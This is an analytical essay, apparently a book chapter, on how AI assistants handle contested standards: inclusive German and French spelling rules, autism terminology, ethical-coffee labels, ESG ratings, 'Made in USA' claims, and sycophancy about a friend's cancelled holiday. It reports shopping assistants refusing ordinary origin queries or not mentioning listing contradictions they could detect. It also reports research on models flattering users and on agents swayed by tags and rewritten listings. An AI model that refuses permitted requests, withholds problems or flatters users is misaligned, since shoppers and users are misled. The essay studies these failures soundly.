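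### One vacancy in German

If the clinic is in Munich, the manager has several ways to say that it is looking for a doctor.

| Form | German | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine for everyone | "Wir suchen einen Arzt." | Readers may picture a man. |
| Both forms | "Wir suchen eine Ärztin oder einen Arzt." | It is longer, and names only women and men. |
| Gender star | "Wir suchen eine*n Ärzt*in." | It breaks up the words, and the masculine "Arzt" no longer appears intact. |
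| Neutral noun | "Wir suchen ärztliches Personal." | "Medical staff" is vaguer, and hides that there is one post. |

Writers who use the star usually intend it to include people who are neither women nor men. (Many German adverts keep the masculine noun and add "(m/w/d)", for male, female and diverse.) French writers use a middle dot in a similar way, as in "conseiller·e·s" for councillors.

The Belgian academy's *Lettre ouverte sur l'écriture inclusive* warns against confusing inclusive writing with inclusive spelling. Most official bans concern spelling. They forbid the star or the dot but still let writers name both sexes, which some of the same authorities require.

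### What the German council decided

The Council for German Orthography maintains the official spelling rules. In *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2021), it said that writers should address everyone in a gender-fair way, but that this is a social task spelling rules alone can't accomplish. It declined to accept the star, the underscore or the colon inside words. In July 2023 it unanimously classed them as special characters, like % and §. Lobin, who sits on the council, writes in *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat* (2023) that newspapers variously reported that the council had failed, that it was still banning the forms, and that it had half recognised them.

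People still cite the council for opposite conclusions. In June 2026 an Austrian member of parliament argued that the official rules are binding and do not provide for such characters, according to OTS's *Bildungsausschuss beschließt Ausschussfeststellung zum FPÖ-Antrag zur "Genderideologie"* (2026). German scholars at the Universität Gießen reply that nothing in the rules justifies marking the star as an error. In December 2023 the council called usage "still in flux" and left the marking of schoolwork to school policy.

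Members of the Goethe-Institut, which promotes German culture abroad, adopted statutes that used the star throughout. After the Foreign Office, the institute's main funder, intervened, the board cited the council and allowed only neutral nouns and paired forms. *Kulturkampf*, a report on the German news site queer.de, quotes a former council member, Kathrin Kunkel-Razum, who told the board that no ban follows from the council's findings. An assistant that wrote "the council forbids the star" would present one side's interpretation as the council's ruling.

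### Bans and requirements

Governments have gone further than the council. Since April 2024, Bavaria has banned the star and similar signs in the official writing of its authorities, schools and universities. The Austrian state of Styria adopted a similar rule for its whole administration in 2026, according to 5 Minuten's *Jetzt ist es offiziell*. Under the Styrian rule, officials are to use neutral terms where possible and otherwise name both women and men.

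German federal ministries disagree about the gender star. Berliner Zeitung's *Genderstern in der Bundesregierung* (2026) reports that the Foreign Office bans it and checks compliance, while the health ministry bans it without checking. The environment and development ministries still allow it. The family ministry makes exceptions for particular audiences.

Some employers require gender-fair wording. A federal maritime office dismissed its radiation protection officer after she refused to use neutral or paired forms throughout an official document. She had used the masculine form even for her own post. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung weiter für "geschlechtergerechte Sprache"* (2026) reports that she won in court, but only because this wording was not part of her duties. The court indicated that an employer may instruct staff to use gender-fair wording.

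So the assistant needs to know who will publish the advert before it chooses a form. A Bavarian state hospital has to avoid the star, but a private clinic can use it because the official spelling rules bind only schools and public administration, as the council confirmed in 2025.

### The Académie and the French courts

The Académie française, founded in the seventeenth century to look after the language, declared unanimously in 2017 that inclusive spelling put French in "mortal peril", as the deputy Marie-France Lorho recalled in *Écriture inclusive au Conseil de l'Europe*. But the Académie can't simply forbid it. On 31 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed two plaques in Paris's city hall that use a dot to show both forms of a word. The lower court had reasoned that the dot doesn't make the text a foreign language. A member of the association that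 sued objected that a spelling that isn't foreign isn't necessarily French, according to Bouhadjera (2026), in *Après le Conseil d'État, l'écriture inclusive portée devant la justice européenne*. The association said it would go to the European Court of Human Rights.

The same court had earlier upheld a ban on the dot in schools. The Conseil d'État's *The ban on the use of certain elements of inclusive writing* explains that the ban helps pupils learn to read. The circular containing the ban also requires teachers to use feminine titles for posts held by women.

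France's culture ministry set out the general position in April 2026 in *Validation par le Conseil d'État de l'usage de l'écriture dite « inclusive »*, a reply to the deputy Blanc. Vacancy notices in the state's official journal should use formulas such as "le candidat ou la candidate". The dot, as in "candidat·e", is barred there and wherever an administrative text has to be especially clear. These rules don't bind local authorities, and the state can't dictate private people's wording at all, so a private clinic in Lyon is free to use the dot.

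This may change. *Proposition de loi visant à protéger la langue française* (Le Fur, Bazin-Malgras and colleagues, 2026) proposed banning such spellings in public documents and throughout public space. Its definition includes parentheses, so the ban might apply to the "assistant(e)" that French employers have written for decades. Even without such a law, the city of Clermont-Ferrand has stopped using inclusive spelling in its official texts, calling it an obstacle to reading (Roques, 2026, *Écriture inclusive LV2*).

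The Académie has less authority with writers than a halal certifier has with its customers. Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, who led it for many years, described its task as identifying common usage, which would mean that it follows the people who write French. The ministry quotes her in its reply to Blanc. The open letter *Que l'Académie tienne sa langue, pas la nôtre* (2017), in the magazine Ballast, points out that feminine job titles spread widely against the Académie's advice. A report from the French Sénat now describes them as fully accepted, even by the Académie. The middle dot isn't fully accepted and may never be, but the Académie's opposition alone doesn't show that it won't be.

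### Readers who find the forms hard, and the charge of politics

Blanc argues that inclusive spelling excludes children, learners and people who struggle to read. This objection is serious because it is based on inclusion itself. Le Fur and colleagues support it with a 2007 report by a French medical research institute, which they say found that complicated written forms penalise learners and people with reading disorders. As they describe it, the finding is about complexity in general, so it makes the objection plausible but doesn't show how much a single dot in a job advert slows readers down.

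The usual reply is to change the wording instead of the spelling. "Le candidat ou la candidate" has no broken words, and a neutral noun is shorter. This answers the objection for women but only partly for others, because the paired form names two sexes. A staff group at the Goethe-Institut insists that gender-fair language should acknowledge people outside that division. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that people who are permanently neither male nor female are protected against discrimination, as the council notes in *Die Entwicklung und Bewertung des Themas „Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung"* (2021). The ruling doesn't prescribe a spelling, but it makes these readers hard to dismiss as marginal.

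Neutral nouns come closest to satisfying everyone. The Goethe-Institut's new rule allows "Lehrkräfte" (teaching staff), which includes people of any gender and contains no special sign. German has no equally convenient word for "doctor", so the manager has to compromise. A paired form is probably the best default for a German public notice, and the assistant should say whom that form leaves unnamed.

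Critics also object that the forms carry a political position. A bill in the French Sénat links them to "political agendas" and wants official texts to stay neutral. Some readers will certainly take a star as a political signal, whatever the manager intended. But after years of public argument, the bare masculine can send a signal too, and Der Spiegel saw signs of a culture war in the Foreign Office's ban. The Conseil d'État didn't think the Paris plaques violated the neutrality of public services. An assistant can warn the manager how readers may take either choice. It shouldn't describe one of them as the version without politics. (The American procurement rule on "woke" AI raises a similar problem.)

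The manager might say that "his" already includes everyone, so her draft needs no change. That is a real view of what inclusion means, and French schools teach the generic masculine as a rule of grammar, but English has no comparable rule. The assistant could ask whether she would be equally happy with "her expertise" as a form that covers men. If she wouldn't, she is probably using "inclusive" to mean whatever she had already written.

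### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

With the patients, the dispute is instead over what to call a particular group. Supporters of "person with autism" want to put the person before the diagnosis. Many autistic people answer that autism is part of who they are, and that nobody says "a person with femaleness".

In *Which Terms Should Be Used to Describe Autism?* (2016), Kenny, Hattersley and colleagues surveyed 3,470 people in Britain, including autistic adults, parents and professionals. Respondents could endorse more than one term.

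| Term | Autistic adults | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| "Autistic" | 61% | 38% |
| "Person with autism" | 28% | 49% |

A professional who follows colleagues' habits will therefore often choose the form that fewer autistic adults endorse. But when Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren surveyed 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands for *"Autistic Person" or "Person with Autism"?* (2023), 68% preferred the person-first form in Dutch. An assistant that translates the clinic's advert from English shouldn't assume that autistic people who speak the other language prefer the same form.

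The British survey is ten years old, and preferences may have changed since. Questionnaires like these also tend to miss people who can't easily fill them in, including many autistic people with severe learning disabilities, whose parents or carers may be the only people who speak for them.

### Whose word counts

Official bodies and professional guides don't settle the matter. The United Nations uses person-first wording in the title of its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The American Psychological Association accepts both forms in its style guide and tells writers to defer to the preference of the group or person described.

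When clinicians and autistic people disagree about wording, an assistant has good reason to follow autistic people's preference. Clinicians know more than most patients about how to diagnose autism, but they can't infer from this how a patient wants to be addressed. The patient may see the word in every letter the clinic sends. Autistic people also never agreed to let professionals name them, whereas a believer who relies on a halal certifier has accepted its authority.

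A group can say which respectful term it prefers, but that doesn't give it authority over every claim in the text, such as how common autism is. Its members also disagree about terms, and the 61% in the British survey can't decide for the others, just as a majority of Muslims couldn't decide which chicken one man should eat.

The survey is therefore only a starting guess about what one particular person prefers. If the clinic is writing to a patient who calls himself "a man with autism", the assistant should use his words rather than correct them for the sake of inclusion, even if most autistic adults in his country would choose differently.

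An advert about patients in general can't follow each person's preference. The manager could go with the majority in the country where the advert will appear, which in Britain favours "autistic patients". Or she could look for a term that few people reject. Kenny and colleagues found that "on the autism spectrum" was among the most widely endorsed terms across all their groups, so "patients on the autism spectrum" may be a safer choice, though it is three words longer. But people can endorse a term without preferring it, and some autistic people will find this one evasive.

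### What models do by default

Models have default leanings on these words. In *Do Language Models Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Watson, Lee and colleagues studied how models use English job titles, such as "congressman" and "congressperson", and the singular "they". When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the models made choices most like those they made when told to align with conservative values. They also used gender-neutral forms more often when the prompt was more explicit about the choice of language. A manager who asks for an advert in "natural English" may therefore get different wording than a manager who asks about gendered language, without meaning to take a position.

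Translation can also hide the choice. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) tested eight English-to-German translation systems and found that most produced mainly masculine forms and rarely neutral ones. If a similar system translates "doctors" in the clinic's English advert as the masculine "Ärzte", the manager may never learn that there was a choice.

Language models are also unreliable at judging whether a text treats people well. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and had trained annotators mark those that demean autistic people. Language models did not reliably identify these sentences, and their judgments often differed from the annotators'. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, an assistant's assurance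 that an advert is "now inclusive" is weak evidence that it is.

A proxy for inclusiveness is much easier to check than inclusiveness itself. According to *Kulturkampf*, staff at the German Foreign Office report that colleagues use AI programs to find remaining gender stars in documents. An employer with the opposite policy could use software to insert them. Both tasks are simple because a star is a character in the text. Neither program would detect that an advert requires a driving licence the job doesn't need, which may keep more disabled doctors from applying than any pronoun would.

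### People who are described but not consulted

When the woman in the first example divides her mother's things, her brother will see the proposal and can object. The clinic's patients may never see the advert, and a doctor who feels unwelcome probably won't apply. The manager won't hear from either, so she could easily conclude that her wording suits everyone.

This gives the assistant a reason to look beyond the manager's own conception of "inclusive", but it still shouldn't claim to speak for the people who are missing. Generating a paragraph about how autistic patients feel, however fluent, is not the same as consulting them. Survey results are better, provided the assistant gives the country and the date. For a notice that will hang in the waiting room for years, the manager could show the draft to a few patients or a local autistic-led group, which might take her an afternoon.

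She is still the author, and reasonable people use most of the disputed forms. If she prefers "patients with autism" after the assistant tells her that many autistic adults in Britain don't, it should write that, and not nag her by repeating the point in every later draft. If she wanted a word that patients widely consider an insult, and asked the assistant to call the advert inclusive anyway, it should refuse to call it that.

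With a request as short as hers, the assistant can make the changes few people would dispute and tell her about any choice that is contested. It might return "You will use your skills to treat autistic patients" and add: "I removed 'his' and simplified the sentence. Surveys in Britain suggest more autistic adults favour 'autistic' than 'with autism', but if your patients have told you they prefer something else, I'd use their term."

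## "Ethical" and "sustainable" purchases: labels and ratings as proxies for AI agents

The clinic manager can read the finished advert and judge whether it is inclusive. A man who tells his agent "From now on, buy me ethical coffee" can't check the result in the same way, because nothing in the bag shows what the grower paid the pickers or whether he cleared a forest to plant the crop. The agent can't visit the farm either, so it has to rely on labels, certificates and ratings as proxies.

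### From the man's word to a bag of coffee

A label is informative only if several people do their work well. A certifier writes criteria for ethical coffee, an auditor checks farms against them, and growers who pass may use the label. A seller then describes the coffee on a website, and the agent reads the description and chooses.

| Link | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's standard | The agent assumes the wrong one. | He cares about the pickers' pay, but the agent looks for low emissions. |
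| The certifier's criteria | They leave out something he cares about. | The rules ban child labour but set no minimum wage. |
| The audit | The auditor misses a breach. | She visits outside the harvest, when there are no pickers to interview. |
| The label | It covers only part of the product, or the seller has no right to it. | Half the beans in a blend come from certified farms. |
| The listing text | The seller exaggerates or omits facts. | The page promises "ethical sourcing" but names no certifier. |
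| The agent's choice | Something irrelevant sways the agent. | It picks the coffee at the top of the page. |

"Ethical" covers several concerns, which people rank differently. *From Query to Conscience* (van der Sluis, Azzopardi and Meier, 2025) cites a survey of 364 shoppers in Portugal, most of whom considered themselves socially responsible. The main concern was labour and human rights for 31% of the shoppers, the environment for 23% and animal welfare for 17%, while 27% cared about all three. In a German survey, animal rights came first. An agent that took "ethical" to mean "good for the environment" would miss the main concern of nearly half the shoppers in the Portuguese survey.

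Most shoppers don't investigate the later links. Van der Sluis and colleagues asked 601 people about a recent purchase worth at least $100. Even in the most ethically minded group, people had only a 42% chance of considering the product's ethics, and those who did had a 63% chance of looking for information. In an earlier survey, people who looked had trouble finding, understanding and trusting the details, and comparing products. An agent can read a certifier's criteria in seconds, so it could take over much of this work.

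### What a label catches and misses

Suppose a website sells 1,000 coffees, and 200 of them meet the man's standard. A label appears on 150 coffees, of which 120 meet it. (These are made-up numbers.)

| | Meets his standard | Doesn't meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Unlabelled | 80 | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the agent buys only labelled coffee, it gets him a suitable one 80% of the time (120 of 150). Picking at random would succeed only 20% of the time, so the label helps a lot. But the agent never considers 40% of the suitable coffees (80 of 200). Many of these may come from small growers who farm the way he wants but can't pay for certification.

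The 30 labelled coffees that don't meet the man's standard can fall short for different reasons. Perhaps 10 of the growers broke the certifier's rules without the auditor noticing. The other 20 may have followed every rule, but the rules don't cover something the man cares about. Perfect audits would remove the first 10 and raise the agent's success rate to about 86% (120 of 140). To avoid the other 20, the agent has to find out what the man means and compare it with the certifier's criteria.

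The man loses very little by missing these coffees, since he needs only one good bag a month. The growers lose more, especially if a million agents follow the same rule and never consider unlabelled coffees. A café owner who wants an interesting range would also have a reason to consider them.

The agent could investigate the unlabelled coffees itself, using growers' websites and news reports. Suppose it correctly judges 90% of the suitable coffees and 90% of the unsuitable ones. It would approve 72 of the 80 suitable coffees, but also 77 of the 770 unsuitable ones. Fewer than half of the 149 coffees it approved would be suitable, because most of the unlabelled coffees are unsuitable. If it bought from these as well as from the labelled coffees, it would miss only 8 suitable ones, but its success rate would fall from 80% to 64%. The research would be more useful for picking out a few promising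 growers, whom the agent could then ask for evidence.

### When raters disagree about the same company

A coffee either has the label or doesn't, but people who want "sustainable" investments often use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The agencies that produce these ratings disagree a lot. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores always rose and fell together.

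"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" traces the disagreement between rating agencies to three sources: which issues they include, how they measure each issue, and how much weight they give it. Suppose two agencies rate a coffee company out of ten. The first looks at emissions and the treatment of workers. It gives the company 8 for emissions and, because the company has a good written labour policy, 8 for the treatment of workers, so the average is 8. The second agency also gives 8 for emissions, but it judges the treatment of workers by lawsuits and gives the company 4. It adds a 3 for political lobbying, which the first agency ignores, and the average is 5. A third agency could accept all of the second agency's scores but count emissions for half the total and the other two issues for a quarter each, which gives 5.75.

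In the actual ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The researchers also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the company's scores on individual issues. Their main data are from 2014, so the figures may no longer hold.

ESG ratings are therefore a different kind of proxy from halal certificates. A shopper who insists on one halal certifier has usually taken a position on a question such as whether animals may be stunned before slaughter. An investor who uses one ESG agency may have no opinion on whether a written policy or a lawsuit is better evidence of how a company treats its workers, and may not know that the agencies differ on it. An agent that averages the ratings hides this disagreement without resolving it. If the investor cares mostly about emissions, the agent will serve her better by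 finding the company's reported emissions and saying who checked them than by quoting an overall score that also reflects the make-up of the board.

She can also check different raters until one approves the company she wants, as the saver could with Shariah screens. She will often find one because the ratings correlate so weakly.

### European rules on labels and green claims

The European Union has tried to strengthen the links between the audit and the listing with Directive 2024/825. The directive bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring of compliance. It also bans broad environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" or "green" when the seller can't demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Sellers may not make a claim about a whole product that is true of only one part,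 such as the packaging, or call a product carbon neutral on the grounds that they have paid to offset its emissions elsewhere.

Under the directive, member states must apply these rules through national laws from 27 September 2026. Governments sometimes adopt such laws late, so an agent should check whether the rules are in force in the country where it is shopping. Where they are, an unsupported "eco-friendly" claim in a listing is a reason to be suspicious of the seller.

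The directive doesn't define ethical or sustainable coffee, so a label with undemanding criteria can still be legal if the scheme behind it is properly organised. The ban on vague claims is about environmental claims, so it doesn't cover a seller who writes "ethical" and means the pickers' wages, though general rules against misleading advertising still apply.

### "Made in USA", a claim with a legal test

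American law does define "American-made", a claim that many people consider when they try to shop responsibly. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Request for Investigation of Online Marketplace AI Shopping Tools* (2026) cites a 2025 poll of 2,201 American adults in which 76% said they preferred to buy American-made products if possible, most often because this creates jobs and helps the economy. The alliance, a partnership between manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, commissioned the poll and has an obvious interest in the result.

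The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires that "all or virtually all" of a product be American before a seller can call it "Made in USA" without qualification. In a letter to Amazon, the FTC explained that such a product should contain no more than negligible foreign content. Cozen O'Connor's *President Trump's New Executive Order on Made in the USA Claims* lists the three conditions in the agency's labelling rule:

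- final assembly or processing takes place in the United States
- all significant processing takes place there
- all or virtually all ingredients or components are made and sourced there

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a recent case in which the bootmaker Oak Street advertised its shoes as "Handcrafted in the USA" and said it used no pre-assembled components from overseas. The FTC alleged that the uppers came from the Dominican Republic and the outsoles from Brazil. If so, the third condition rules out the claim, however much work Oak Street's American staff did on the shoes.

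"Virtually all" is still somewhat vague, but neither the shopper nor the seller can redefine it. The legal test may also be stricter than the shopper needs. Someone who wants to support American jobs might be happy with a boot that American workers stitch from imported leather. An agent can offer her that boot if it describes the boot accurately and doesn't call it "Made in USA".

### Assistants that belong to the shop

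A clear legal test helps a shopper only if the agent applies it. *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), published on 30 July by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, examined how Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky handled American-origin claims. In both cases, the same company ran the shop and the assistant.

The researchers asked Alexa for fly-fishing reels made in the USA, and it replied that it had no access to that information. When they asked about reels made in China, it produced a detailed list with recommendations (Steiner, 2026, *Study Says Amazon, Walmart Suppress American Made*). Alexa did find American reels when they changed "Made in the USA" to "in USA" (Baratta, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

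The researchers also tested listings that contradicted themselves, for example with "Made in USA" in the title and "imported" further down the page. Both assistants could generally identify the mismatch when asked, but otherwise kept displaying or recommending such products, according to Callahan (2026), in *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle*. In one exchange, Alexa acknowledged that an Amazon comparison chart had wrongly presented some T-shirts as American.

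Sparky was inconsistent too. It first declined the Journal's request to assess the "Made in USA" claims in a shopping basket. After a small change in wording, it ranked the same products from "high confidence" to "low confidence/likely not U.S. made".

Amazon disputes the report. It told FOX 29 (*Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers*, 2026) that it displays the country of origin on product pages when manufacturers or sellers supply it, and that the suggestion that it intentionally withholds this information "is incorrect". It also said it was working to make Alexa better at providing the country of origin. Walmart did not immediately comment.

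These exchanges show that the assistants sometimes fail to volunteer a problem they can detect, but not how often. *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud* (Adams, 2026) reports that the researchers found dozens of mislabelled products and said that only their own time had limited the number. Because they were looking for bad listings, their collection can't be used to estimate what proportion of all listings are false, or how many contradictions the assistants would miss in ordinary use.

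The report's evidence about motive is weaker. Meyer and Harris rely partly on what the assistants wrote about their owners. Alexa told them that 40% to 50% of Amazon's active sellers are based in China and that a filter for American goods would draw shoppers away from them. Godoy's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect made in USA fraud* quotes Sparky calling Walmart's inaction "a business calculation, not a legal justification". A language model can write a plausible explanation of a company's policy without any record of how the company made it. Sparky also gave the Journal a different explanation, that its earlier refusal had been "overly cautious". Amazon may have wanted Alexa to avoid a phrase with a strict legal meaning, which would explain why "in USA" worked when "made in the USA" didn't. It's reasonable to suspect commercial interest, but the transcripts aren't enough to confirm it.

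Whatever the motive for refusing, a shopper who asks in the ordinary way and gets a refusal may well conclude that Amazon has no information about American reels, and buy a Chinese one. The Alliance for American Manufacturing asked the FTC on 26 August to examine whether such refusals are accurate when the information appears elsewhere on the site. It also wants to know whether the marketplaces use their tools to catch false claims.

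An independent agent could compare a product's title with its specifications in the same way before every purchase. The check takes little effort and would catch careless sellers, but a seller who enters "USA" in every field would pass it.

### Badges, ratings and wording

Even an agent with no ties to a shop has to choose from the shop's pages, and much of what they show is unrelated to the user's standard. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES to measure how these details affect an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products from one category, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a good product for a typical person.

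If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" tag raised this to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. The researchers assigned the tags at random, so the tagged products were no better on average than the others.

These percentages come from a statistical model in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by a fixed amount. For Claude, the tag has a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by e to the power 1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, and the tag raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%. Under the same model, a seller could add the tag and raise the price by 92% before Claude became less likely to choose the product than it was at the original price without the tag. A £5 tube of toothpaste could therefore cost £9.60.

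An extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to 8% or 9%. All three models chose products from the top row more often, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

Sellers can also influence an agent through the wording of a listing. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. In three quarters of the tests, sales didn't change significantly. In the rest they often jumped, and one phone cover gained almost 24 percentage points when Gemini was the buying agent. A coffee seller might get a similar boost by adding a few sentences about caring for growers, without changing anything on the farm.

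ABxLab, another test system, alters web pages before an agent reads them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it to test 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. They varied the order, prices and ratings of products and added persuasive messages, such as appeals to authority or popularity. The agents reacted to these changes much more strongly than people did, even when a message was the only difference between products.

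But when a user stated a preference, such as a tight budget, the agents treated it almost as a hard rule. Similarly, the newest models in the ACES study almost never made a mistake when the researchers told them to buy a particular colour or brand, or to stay within a budget.

This suggests that a more specific request could reduce the influence of badges. "Ethical" gives an agent nothing definite to look for, so it may fall back on star ratings and a comforting description. "Only coffee from farms on this certifier's register" is a condition it can check, just as it can check a colour. The drawback is that the agent will follow the rule strictly and never consider the 80 good coffees without a label.

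Neither study settles how agents respond to ethical labels. ACES didn't include any, and they aren't among the types of message that Cherep and colleagues list. There is some evidence about people. ESRI's *“Eco-labels” lead shoppers to choose more sustainable clothes* describes an experiment in which the Irish research institute showed one group a colour-coded score from A to E on every product. That group chose 20% more sustainable items than people who saw no labels, and the score worked twice as well as the institute's other type of label. A score on every product also lets agents distinguish a bad product from one that nobody has assessed.

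Agents may respond to such a score more strongly than people do, as they do to star ratings, or they may ignore it unless the user mentions the environment. Their response could also change with each new model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top.

### What the agent should disclose

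Despite these weaknesses, a reputable label is usually a better basis for the man's coffee order than the agent's own impression of which growers seem decent. He can find out who issued the label, read the criteria and complain if a farm breaks them. Once somebody has chosen the label, the result doesn't depend on the developer's views on fair wages or pesticides. A label can also act as an external check, because the agent can't add his favourite cheap coffee to the register to please him.

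But someone has to choose the label, and an agent that does so without telling the user has made most of the ethical decision for him. It should ask what he cares about most, or at least tell him what it assumed. It should also say how far it checked. Finding the farm on the certifier's register is stronger evidence than reading the word "certified" in a listing, but even then the agent doesn't know how the farm treats its workers.

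The agent's explanation can also introduce errors. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) warns that language models can produce plausible but unsubstantiated claims about a product unless they base what they write on verified information. An agent that found a certificate about wages might add that the coffee is also good for the rainforest, because coffee advertisements often make both claims. It should mention only what the certificate covers.

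For the first order, the agent might write: "I took 'ethical' to mean fair treatment of workers. This coffee's certifier sets rules on pay and child labour, and the farm is on its current register. The label doesn't cover pesticides. I only looked at labelled coffees, so I may have missed small growers who can't afford certification." He can read this in a few seconds and correct any part of it. For later orders, the agent needs to send a new message only if something changes, such as the farm dropping off the register.

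An assistant that belongs to a shop should also tell the buyer so, and say whether it searched only that shop. If it notices a contradiction in a listing, it should mention this before he pays, even if he didn't ask.

The user might reply that he has visited an unlabeled farm in Honduras and trusts the woman who runs it. The agent should then buy her coffee, because the user has seen how she treats her pickers, and the label was only a substitute for that knowledge.

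## "Was I fair?": when the user's wishes replace the standard

A man who asks an assistant to judge his conduct may want to overrule its verdict just because he dislikes it, whereas the coffee buyer can overrule a label because he has seen the farm.

Suppose a user booked a holiday cottage with a friend, who owed him £300 for her half. Four days before the trip, her father went into hospital and she pulled out. He went alone and made her pay the full £300. They are no longer speaking. He describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks, "Was I fair?" Some people would say he was, because she had agreed to pay. Others would say he wasn't, because friends should share bad luck.

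### What he keeps and what he loses

If a user asks "Was I fair?" and the assistant says yes because it infers that he hopes for a yes, he can still tell his friend that he asked for an outside opinion, or show the reply to people who know them both. They will take the word "fair" seriously because they assume the assistant could have said no. Similarly, an employer who praises everyone in job references can mislead readers only as long as they don't know that he does this.

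He also doesn't learn whether he was fair, though he probably asked because part of him wasn't sure. If he was in the wrong, he may also lose the friendship because of the reply. Agreeing with him hollows out the standard of fairness, and this is harder to notice than switching between Shariah screens, because nobody has named a rulebook that he could be caught abandoning.

Section 258 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) explains what has gone wrong. Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" on every day he has it. He can't define "S" in words and has only his impression that today's sensation is the same as the earlier ones, so he objects that he has no criterion of correctness. If "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", he says, then he can't talk about "right" here.

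If an assistant counts whatever seems fair to a user as fair, the user can't turn out to be wrong, so the answer "yes, you were fair" only repeats what the user already feels. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

Philosophers disagree about how much the diary passage proves about language. The man is in a better position than the diarist because he has several ways to find out whether he was unfair. He could ask the friend he quarrelled with or people who know them both, and he could consider the times he has cancelled or been cancelled on. An assistant that follows his wishes uses none of this evidence.

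### Standards people set for themselves

The strongest objection is that people may set their own standards. A runner can decide to train four times a week, so it seems the man can also decide what "fair" means in his own life. If he has his own idea of fairness, an assistant that holds him to a different one is projecting.

To a large extent he can, because a rule he wrote himself can still go against him, and so works as an external check. Suppose he wrote to his friends in January, before anyone had booked anything: "Whoever cancels still pays their share, whatever the reason." This rule supports him over the £300. But if he catches flu in August and misses a trip, he owes his share too, however much he would like an exception.

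Now suppose he never sent that message. In June he says that people who cancel should pay, and in August he says that illness is nobody's fault and asks for his money back. Each is a reasonable view of fairness, and he may sincerely hold each one at the time, but together they mean that he never pays. He can write his own standard, but he is wrong to let it change with the verdict he wants.

He can still change his mind if the flu convinces him that his January rule was too harsh. But if illness excuses him, her father's illness probably excuses her, so he should offer to return at least some of the £300. An assistant can accept his new rule and point this out.

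Most people have no written rule when a quarrel starts, but the assistant can get part of the benefit of one by asking the user for a rule before it gives a verdict. In a dispute over a cancellation, it could ask, "If your father had been in hospital and you had cancelled, what would you have expected to pay?" The user may guess where the question leads, so the answer is weaker evidence than a rule written before the quarrel, but the user will find it harder to change afterwards.

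Fixing a rule in advance doesn't make it fair. "I never pay when plans change" is also a fixed rule, and it can hardly ever cost the man anything. His friend may not have accepted the January rule either. The assistant should distinguish "you kept to your rule" from "you were fair to her". The runner can set her own standard because her training plan affects only her, but the man's rule decides who bears a loss, so his friend can dispute it.

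### The same quarrel from each side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Researchers often measure it with posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on whether they were at fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

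But a model's verdict can differ from the forum's without being flattery. The forum's members mostly apply American and other Western norms, and it might be defensible for a model to apply different ones. Researchers need a test that doesn't assume the forum is right.

One such check is to give a model the same dispute from each side, in separate conversations. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELEPHANT* with 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the original writer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view, then asked eleven models for only a verdict on each version. Whichever norms a model follows, it shouldn't clear both people if only one of them can be in the right.

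On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small model Llama 3 8B. When the models could write freely, they accepted both people's framing of the events in 76% of disputes.

A hypothetical example shows why nobody needs to know who was right. Suppose that in each of 100 disputes exactly one person is in the right, and the assistant hears each dispute from both sides, so it gives 200 verdicts.

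| What the assistant tells the two people | Disputes | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both were fair | 40 | 40 |
| Both were unfair | 10 | 10 |
| One was fair and the other wasn't | 50 | Between 0 and 100 |

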